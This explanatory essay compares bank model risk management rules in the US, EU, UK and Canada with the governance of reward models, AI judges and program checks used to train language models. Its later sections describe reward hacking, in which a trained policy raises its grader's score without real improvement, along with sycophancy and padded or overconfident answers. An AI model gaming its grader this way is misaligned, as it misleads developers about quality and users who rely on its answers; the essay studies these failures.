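# Governing reward models and AI judges with bank-style model risk management

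## What credit scores, reward models and AI judges do

Banks use model risk management to list, test, monitor and control their models, including the formulas that estimate which borrowers will repay. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong, or on a sound model used for the wrong purpose. Companies that build AI systems now also depend on scoring models, which grade an AI system's answers. The companies use these grades to train the system and to help decide whether to release it. Some of the banks' controls seem to fit these graders. Whether they do, and whether the law should require them, depends a good deal on how each kind of score is produced and used.

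### The credit score

A credit-scoring model estimates how likely a borrower is to default, that is, to stop repaying. Its inputs are facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and past missed payments. To build the model, the lender takes old loans whose outcomes it already knows, marks each one 1 for default or 0 for repayment, and fits a formula that links the inputs to the marks. The usual formula is logistic regression. *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9* (2023) calls it ubiquitous in banking and traces its use on loan applications to a paper of 1980. It has this form:

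p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

The x's are the inputs, the b's are weights, and p is the probability of default. The weighted sum inside the brackets can be any number, and the rest of the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of −2 gives about 12%, and a sum of −4 gives about 2%. The lender fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the ones that make the defaults and repayments in the old data as probable as possible.

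Scorecards often use bands instead of raw numbers. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a method in which the modeller splits each input into bands and gives each band a value called its weight of evidence. To calculate it, the modeller divides the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band by the share of all defaulters who do, then takes the natural logarithm of the result. If a band holds 30% of the good borrowers and 10% of the defaulters, its value is ln 3, or about 1.1. A lender can then print the model as a card of points and see what each input contributed to an applicant's total.

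*Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) gives worked examples of credit scoring. On its scorecard for instalment loans, one input earns the applicant between −1 and 61 points, depending on which of five bands the applicant falls in. For cash loans, the paper converts the total score into a probability of default by applying the logistic function to 8.196 − 0.0287 × score (coefficients rounded), so every 24 extra points halve the odds of default. An applicant with 350 points has about a 14% chance of default, and one with 400 points has a 3.6% chance.

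A lender uses a cut-off to turn a borrower's probability of default into a decision. Suppose it earns 10 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 50 on every default. Lending is then profitable on average when the probability of default is below one in six, so the lender declines everyone above that line. A published *Comment* on David Hand's article "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress" points out that no inputs available to lenders cleanly separate future defaulters from everyone else, which is why the standard credit score is a probability compared with a threshold. The lender expects some of the borrowers it accepts to default. It needs the probabilities to be accurate, so that about four in a hundred borrowers given a 4% probability default, and it can check this over time by counting the defaults.

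### The reward model

An answer from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, usually has no later outcome, such as a loan default, that shows whether it was good. Developers instead ask people to judge the answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard training sequence from a statistician's point of view. The company first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then trains it to imitate good answers that people have written. But good answers are expensive to collect, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. So the company has its model write several answers to the same prompt, asks people to compare them, and trains a second model, called the reward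 model, to predict their choices.

A reward model learns from many judgments about which answer people prefer. Liu and colleagues' survey includes an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer.

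To build it, developers commonly take an existing language model, remove the final layer that produces text, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, the reward r. They then need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training again uses maximum likelihood, adjusting the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

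A credit score uses the same mathematics. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, as the credit score is a weighted sum of an applicant's inputs. The reward gap between two answers is then a weighted sum of the differences in their features, and fitting the weights is, as Liu and colleagues say, a logistic regression on those differences. The regression predicts whether A or B wins instead of whether an applicant defaults or repays.

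A lender can name every input on a scorecard, but the features behind a reward are unnamed numbers from inside the language model, 8,192 of them per answer for Meta's LLaMA 70B. The reward formula also omits the constant b₀, because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Adding 10 to every reward would therefore change none of the predictions. Unlike a 4% probability of default, a reward of 4 has meaning only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

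The labels used to train reward models are also more subjective than those used for credit scores, because a preference is someone's judgment rather than an event like a default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgments under time pressure and within a particular culture, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

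### AI judges, rubrics and program checks

Human comparisons are slow and costly, and developers have two ways to use fewer of them. One is the AI judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. An early and influential example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The model under training writes two answers, an AI evaluator picks the better one, and these picks replace human choices in the data used to train a reward model. A judge can also supply the training score directly, without a reward model.

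Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a form in which the judge scores the answer on each criterion and the total is the weighted sum of those scores. For example, a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing the warning signs of a heart attack and 2 for plain wording. An answer that tells the user in plain words to call an ambulance but leaves out the warning signs earns 7 out of 10. As with the scorecard, a reader can see where the points came from.

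Rubrics can be quite detailed, and people don't have to write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to draft 7 to 20 items for each prompt in medicine and science, based on reference answers, and to label each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts for which experts had written yes-or-no criteria, about seven per prompt. The AI judge cost roughly $12 for a whole training run of 50 steps, which helps explain its appeal.

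Another way to reduce the need for human labels is to check outputs with an ordinary program. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on two rewards of this kind. One depended on whether the output was correct, such as whether a mathematical solution was right or code passed its unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one). The other depended on whether the output followed the required format. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 used only program checks in their last stage of training, because every prompt had an unambiguous check and they did not want noise from a reward model to overwhelm the training signal. This approach doesn't work for qualities that such checks can't measure, such as tact, so Liu and colleagues regard program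 checks as a complement to human preferences.

"Grader" is a convenient word for reward models, AI judges and checking programs. OpenAI has used it in the same broad sense in its developer guide, for tools that return a grade between 0 and 1 and range from a simple text match to a separate language model. The company is now retiring that product.

Large developers combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, lists rule-based programs for checking logic, code and instruction following, and model-based checkers for science and mathematics. In StepFun's tests, the model-based checkers gave results about 2% better on average than a plain answer-matching program. For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun used a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. An AI judge graded long research reports against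 a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is much less detailed, but it also describes combining checkable rewards with rewards that a model generates.

### Training, selection and evaluation

The most consequential use of a grader is in reinforcement learning. In each cycle of this training, the AI system produces answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the system being trained the "policy", which here does not mean a rule or law. In the *Autorubric* run, the policy's mean rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training prompts to 0.825 in the third, and then declined.

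Developers usually put a brake on this. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which is, in words, the distance between the trained policy and its starting point. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. It grows as the trained policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The quantity that training tries to maximise is then

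average reward − τ × KL divergence

where τ sets the strength of the brake. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the ideal policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/τ), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the first has a reward higher by 1. With τ = 1, the ideal policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, which is exactly the rate at which the reward model predicts people would prefer it. With τ = 0.1, the policy gives the first answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though the reward model still predicts that about one person in four would prefer the second.

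A grader can also improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n raises the chance of finding a very good answer, but also of finding one that the grader overrates.

The last use is evaluation before release. The developer gives the new model prompts that were kept out of training, and has a grader score its answers or compare them with another model's. The same pairwise formula, applied to whole models instead of single answers, turns thousands of comparisons into a ranking. Liu and colleagues still consider human evaluation the gold standard, but its cost has led many benchmarks to rely partly or wholly on AI judges.

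Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that training graders and evaluation graders do the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. Yet the researchers who build them mostly work separately, and fewer than 10% of the works they cite come from the other field. Sometimes one model serves as both the training grader and the evaluation grader. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), the same Gemini model scored a policy's answers to medical questions during training and then scored the finished policy's answers to new questions, using different criteria written by physicians.

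Banks and AI companies use scores differently. A bank compares an applicant's credit score with a cut-off to decide whether to make the loan. Some applicants learn how to raise their scores, but the bank does not set out to produce applicants who score well. An AI company trains a system to raise its score through thousands of automatic adjustments, although the score is only a stand-in for what the company wants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that even when the rubric is detailed, training pushes the system toward passing the rubric, not directly toward the goal that the rubric approximates.

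## What bank regulators ask for, and how far it binds

Much of American banks' model risk management comes from a document known as SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it jointly in April 2011, and regulators withdrew it in April 2026. The replacement keeps most of its ideas, but over the rest of 2026 the regulators dropped much of the pressure on banks to follow them. Canada has moved in the other direction, and the European Union has binding rules for one class of credit models. A proposal that AI companies do "what banks do" therefore needs to specify which banks and which year.

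### The guidance of 2011

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the 2011 text in 2017 with technical changes. Its copy, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Every model has three parts, which take in information, process it and report the result. In a credit scorecard, these are the applicant's details, the weights or points, and the score given to the loan officer. The inputs can be entirely qualitative, or just an expert's judgment, as long as the output is a number.

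The regulators traced model risk to error and misuse. Errors can enter anywhere between design and installation, including in the theory, the sample, the choice of inputs or the computer code. For example, a scorecard might treat a blank field as "no missed payments". Misuse can make even a sound model dangerous. A lender might build a scorecard on salaried borrowers and then apply it to the self-employed, whose incomes follow different patterns. Banks do this on purpose when they take an existing model into a new market, and by accident when their customers change and nobody notices. Accidental misuse is hard to avoid in AI training because the policy keeps changing while the reward model grades it.

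The 2011 guidance divided validation into three parts, and the current guidance keeps all three. The assessment of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, including why the developers chose the inputs, whether past borrowers in the sample resemble new applicants, and what evidence supports each assumption. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as products, customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. If a scorecard gives 5,000 borrowers a 4% probability of default, about 200 of them should default. If 350 do, the bank has to find out why, and will probably recalibrate or rebuild the model.

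The regulators expected some model risk to remain after validation, so they wanted banks to limit how they used a model, supplement its results with other information, and add a margin of caution where estimates were uncertain. The FDIC's copy adds that this caution does not excuse a bank from improving a poor model. The regulators also wanted banks to assess their models together, because models built on the same data or assumption can all fail at once. That warning also applies to an AI company that builds its reward model and its AI judge from the same language model.

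The regulators wrote that business managers who use a model's results can be useful critics, but seldom object to an error that works in their favour and may decide that a model is safe simply because the results look good. A team whose new AI system has just scored well is in much the same position. Partly for this reason, the guidance asks for "effective challenge", which means criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

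The 2011 text was guidance, which is weaker than a regulation. Still, regulators told banks to make their internal policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations", and banks' complaints about it suggest they took it seriously. The law firm Davis Polk reports a widespread view that the text was too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The FDIC did not expect it to apply to institutions with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

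### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance (Federal Reserve SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13). A consultancy summary, Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, says the guidance preserves the core of the old framework but is more proportionate and less prescriptive. That seems a fair reading of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which retains the three parts of validation, effective challenge, the model inventory, documentation, the warning about misuse and the concern with models that share data or assumptions. The agencies still expect banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

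The guidance now has a much narrower scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may still find it relevant. A "model" must now be a *complex* quantitative method, and the list of theories it may apply no longer includes "mathematical". The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It also excludes rule-based software that always gives the same result for the same input, unless that software is based on a statistical, economic or financial theory.

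The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 it meant the potential for "adverse consequences", including poor strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition covers only adverse *financial* consequences. The change may matter little for a bank, since most of its mistakes end up costing it money, but it would matter a lot for an AI company, because a bad grader could do most of its harm to people outside the firm.

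The agencies want banks to focus on the models with the highest *materiality*, which combines a model's exposure with its purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank can often measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgment about what the model is for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements rank higher. A scorecard that decides $20 billion of mortgages is material because of its exposure. A model covering a small portfolio may still be material if the bank uses it to calculate how much capital the law requires. A model that picks which customers get a leaflet is probably not material on either count, and the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and notice if its use changes.

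The bank then considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex, depends on more assumptions or uses weaker data. AI companies could use this part of the guidance with few changes. For example, a reward model that shapes every answer of a widely used chatbot has far more exposure than one a researcher trains for a week-long experiment.

The agencies have loosened their position on independence. The 2011 text said that critics have stronger incentives when they are more separate from the developers. The new text says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank no longer needs a separate validation department to follow the guidance, although whoever performs effective challenge still needs enough independence to stay objective. Banks should normally validate a model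 before first using it. If a business need is urgent, a bank can use the model before validation, provided that it tells the people concerned about the model's limits and restricts its use or monitors it more closely.

The most quoted sentence in the guidance is "Non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." Its footnote cites rules on the role of guidance that the agencies adopted in 2021, so the sentence changes less legally than it appears to. But SR 11-7 contained no such sentence, and bank staff who want money for validation can no longer argue that examiners will hold the bank to the guidance.

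Another footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their general risk management to decide how to control these systems. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a fraud detector that outputs a probability.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdraws the agency's handbook on model risk management and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. Credit scores are still models, but the OCC's examiners no longer have the document that dealt with them specifically.

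In the same bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information about model risk management, particularly about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026, more than seven months later, the agencies did not appear to have issued the request.

### What an examiner can still do

Under the April guidance, regulators can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The phrase comes from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which does not define it. Such practices can lead to measures including orders to stop, fines for each day they continue and, in the extreme, the end of a bank's deposit insurance.

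In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC defined "unsafe or unsound practice", effective 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The practice must now be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) specifies that harm must be likely, not merely possible, and that damage to reputation alone doesn't count. Some courts had used a 1966 test that referred to the "possible consequences" of a practice.

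The rule also limits when examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding that they expect a bank to fix. They may now issue one only when a practice is imprudent and they could reasonably expect it to cause material financial harm, when it has already caused such harm, or when the bank has broken a banking law. For lesser concerns, they can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank's managers don't have to show to the board.

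A bank might stop validating its scorecard in a year when few borrowers default and the bank is making money. Under the new rule, an examiner would have to argue that material harm was reasonably foreseeable, but the evidence for that would have come from the validation the bank skipped. If the examiner can't make the case, the bank receives an observation, which it may ignore.

Critics made a similar point while the rule was in draft. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which contains the final rule and the agencies' reasons for it, records 36 comments. Some opponents argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that the 2008 crisis had shown how quickly banks' products can change before written regulations catch up. Supporters complained that a high share of examiners' findings had nothing to do with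 financial risk. The agencies sided with the supporters. They said that the claim about early signs did not match their supervisory experience and that critics had not demonstrated the link, but they published no figures in reply to that objection. They also cited Silicon Valley Bank and the other large banks that failed in 2023 as cases where material financial weakness deserved supervisors' attention.

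The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through its own guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to drop the higher threshold, arguing that it could stop examiners from keeping up with risks from AI.

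Under the April guidance and the August rule, most American banks can decide how carefully to check a credit score until it is about to cause them a material financial loss. The main exception is for internal models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. The FDIC's copy of the 2011 text noted that the rules for banks using such models included explicit validation requirements. Breaking these requirements violates the law, so an examiner can act without predicting harm.

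### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap left by the April footnote by publishing a framework for its examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence. The framework deals with ordinary uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

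It has sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring, data governance and independent challenge. The guiding idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent authorized to start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes simple rules-based programs from its definition of a model, whatever they can do.

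Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to a system that changes quickly, gives different answers to the same question or depends on a vendor's continual updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. These sensible adjustments would suit an AI judge quite well. But nearly every verb is a "may" or a "could", and Morrison Foerster confirms that the framework, which helps examiners decide what to ask about, creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks.

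The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Regimes with more force

The strongest requirements apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, they must hold. These banks are tempted to underestimate defaults, because a lower estimate lets them hold less capital, which is profitable until the losses occur.

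In the European Union, the Capital Requirements Regulation is directly binding law, and a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use an internal credit model to calculate its capital requirements. Article 174 requires the bank to validate the model regularly, which includes monitoring its performance and stability, reviewing its specification and testing its outputs against outcomes. These resemble the three parts of validation in the American guidance, but in the EU they are legal duties. Article 185 requires the bank to regularly compare actual defaults in each rating grade with its estimates, and to analyse the reasons when defaults fall outside the expected range. Article 190 requires a credit risk control unit that is independent of the people who grant the loans, and Article 191 requires an audit of the rating systems at least once a year.

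A supervisor that finds a bank isn't meeting the requirements can demand a plan to fix the problems, require more capital or withdraw the bank's permission to use its internal models. The threat is credible because the permission is worth money to the bank. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, revised its guide to internal models in 2025 and added a section on machine learning. The guide explains how the ECB interprets the regulation but doesn't itself create obligations.

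These duties don't apply to a lender that uses a scorecard only to approve loans and calculates its capital by the standard formula, because it needs no such permission. Under the regulation, a bank with an approved model should also use its ratings in lending decisions, so that it can't keep one model for the supervisor and another for the business.

The United Kingdom's main text is supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since May 2024. It sets out five principles, including one on independent validation, for banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Unlike the European regulation, it covers all of these banks' models, not only those used for capital. It states the supervisor's expectations and is not a rule, but a bank that wants to keep its permission has good reason to follow it.

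Canada's new text is the broadest. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers and trust companies as well as banks. Each institution must give every model a risk rating, which determines how often and how closely reviewers examine it. The reviewers must be independent of the developers, and they should review a model again after events such as a change to the algorithm, a new data source or signs of drift. The institution also sets thresholds for acceptable performance and plans for model failure. It should also have processes for AI models that adjust their own parameters. OSFI describes the guideline's contents as expectations, but it contains nothing like the American promise not to criticise.

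| Regime | Validation | Monitoring | Challenger models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 | Expected, preferably by people separate from the developers | Expected | Developers to compare alternative approaches | Guidance, withdrawn April 2026 |
| US guidance of 2026 | Sound practice, normally before first use | Sound practice | Benchmarking against other models is an option | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance |
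| EU capital rules | Required | Required | Not required; comparison with external data is | Binding law for approved internal models |
| UK SS1/23 | Expected, independent | Expected | No rule requires one | Supervisory expectation |
| Canada's E-23, from May 2027 | Expected, independent | Expected, including for drift | Not mentioned; a retired model may serve as a benchmark | Supervisory expectation |

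Validation and monitoring appear in every row. A challenger model, which a bank runs alongside the one in use, is more good modelling practice than a legal requirement.

### Would a reward model or an AI judge count as a model?

These regimes bind financial institutions, so none of them apply to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. But a bank that trained its own customer-service assistant could fall under them, and lawmakers who want to borrow the bank controls will probably start from one of these definitions.

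A reward model easily fits the 2011 definition. It takes in text, applies a statistical theory (the Bradley–Terry model) and produces a number. Its training data consist of people's judgments, which the definition expressly allows. An AI judge that scores an answer 7 out of 10 also fits, since the input can be qualitative if the output is quantitative. A judge that only declares one answer better than another, or marks a criterion "satisfied", is harder to classify because its verdicts become a number only when someone combines them into a win rate or a total. A footnote in the 2011 guidance covers similar cases, advising banks to put qualitative methods through a rigorous control process too, even though they are not models.

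The 2026 definition covers some graders but excludes others that do the same job. A reward model is complex and statistical, but whether it is "generative AI" is debatable, and the agencies don't define the term. It usually starts out as a language model but outputs only a number, as a fraud detector does, so on a literal reading the guidance covers it. The guidance excludes an AI judge because it is a language model that produces text. A company could therefore move a grader out of scope by replacing its reward model with a prompted judge. The unit tests that check an AI system's code are also excluded, because they are rule-based software with no statistical theory behind them.

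Even an ordinary scorecard is no longer certain to count as a model. Adding up an applicant's points is simple arithmetic, but the points come from a statistical theory, which should be enough for the scorecard to qualify. Still, a bank with a short scorecard and a small portfolio could argue that the method isn't complex.

The European regulation covers neither grader, for a different reason. It governs "rating systems", meaning the methods, data and controls that a bank uses to assess credit risk and estimate defaults and losses. This definition is based on purpose, so it doesn't include models that grade chatbot answers. Legislators could take the same approach and define a rule's scope by use, such as scoring outputs to train or release an AI system, without specifying the technology. Such a rule would cover reward models, AI judges and unit tests.

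The British and Canadian definitions of a model are the broadest. Britain's SS1/23 includes qualitative outputs, so it covers an AI judge that writes verdicts as well as a reward model that produces scores. The law firm DWW points out that the previous version of Canada's E-23 covered only quantitative estimates. The new version covers any model that processes input data "to generate results", names AI methods and includes assumptions that rest on judgment. It would therefore cover reward models, AI judges and arguably the rubrics that the judges apply. Financial firms told OSFI, the Canadian regulator, that the definition was too broad, and OSFI replied that it had left it "intentionally broad".

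Broad coverage would be a lot of work for an AI company, which may train and discard many graders in a year. OSFI has institutions identify every model and then exempt those that carry negligible risk, recording each exemption. The institution decides what counts as negligible, at least until an examiner reviews the exemptions.

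## How reward models and AI judges fail

An AI company would need to know how graders fail before it could decide which of its own carry negligible risk. Researchers and AI companies have documented four kinds of failure. Training can keep raising a score long after the answers have stopped improving. A grader can pick up a bias from its training data. A company can combine good graders badly, or connect one to the wrong thing. And a policy that learns to cheat one grader can begin to misbehave on tasks the grader never scored.

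### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the grader's score after true quality has stopped rising. Detecting it requires a measure of true quality throughout training, but human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

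The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold scores well:

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. A true reward of 0 means no improvement on the starting policy. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises early on, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain.

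Take a = 1 and b = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration. At d = 5 the true reward is about 2.6. It peaks at about 3.1 where ln d = (a − b)/b = 2.33, or d near 10, and falls to about 2.0 by d = 20. At d = 28 the policy is no better than it was before training, although the reward model scores it far higher.

A small drop in b, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from about d = 10 to d = 20 and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0. Gao and colleagues found that b shrank smoothly as they made the reward model larger, while a stayed the same. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

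Developers use a KL penalty to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the true reward at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping the run sooner. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also noted that the formula probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in reward.

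They fitted a slightly different curve, d(a − bd), to best-of-n sampling, in which the grader picks the best of n answers. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not produce the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, both following a bell curve with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better in true quality, because half of the excess is luck. Pushing the score higher still improves the answers, but at half the apparent rate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a likely explanation for the fall when the scores come from an AI judge. It treats a judge's score as the sum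 of true quality, bias and noise. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task well, occurs when training raises the score through bias while true quality stalls or falls.

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and a simulated source of truth, but the pattern has also appeared in quite different settings. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits those policies when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

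AI judges have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of difficult medical questions. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, which cost 20 times as much, graded the answers. The two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The drop was larger on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Late in the medical run, the model was earning 98% of the available reward on its training prompts, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the run was going very well.

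The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. But the policy's answers also became more uniform and template-like late in training, which fits the hacking explanation better.

One proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. This raised the average score on science questions late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, but the best of these runs still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

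Buying more human labels is the obvious alternative, and here the returns diminish sharply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the improvement that a policy can achieve:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality among answers. With p at its maximum of 1 and no limit on K, the improvement from 600 comparisons is at most 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the maximum rises only to 5.2σ.

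The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy's distance from its starting point grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving further risks over-optimisation without raising the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth. A curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99% of the variation in the best reward reached by their smallest reward models, against 57% for a straight line. A curve based on plain ln M did almost as well, so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support its exact form. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not run reinforcement learning.

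Repeatedly retraining the reward model on people's judgments of the policy's latest answers has a similar limit. It slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Learned bias

A policy in training can exploit errors in its grader, and several of these errors are common enough to have names. Length bias is the best known. The answers people choose in preference datasets tend to be longer than the ones they reject, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. People also tend to reward answers that agree with them, which teaches reward models to favour flattery, called "sycophancy" in the research literature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists many more, including biases towards redundant white space and supporting details that the language model made up.

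In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured these biases in five reward models, including the one that then led a standard accuracy ranking. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

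None of the five did. The oldest design performed at chance on answers of ordinary length but usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded, so it was rewarding the padding. Several newer models had been trained on data curated to remove the preference for length. They penalised long answers instead, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long right one.

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Adding this to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the answer was wrong, all five models scored the unhedged version higher. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it is right, which is a problem when people ask it about their symptoms or taxes.

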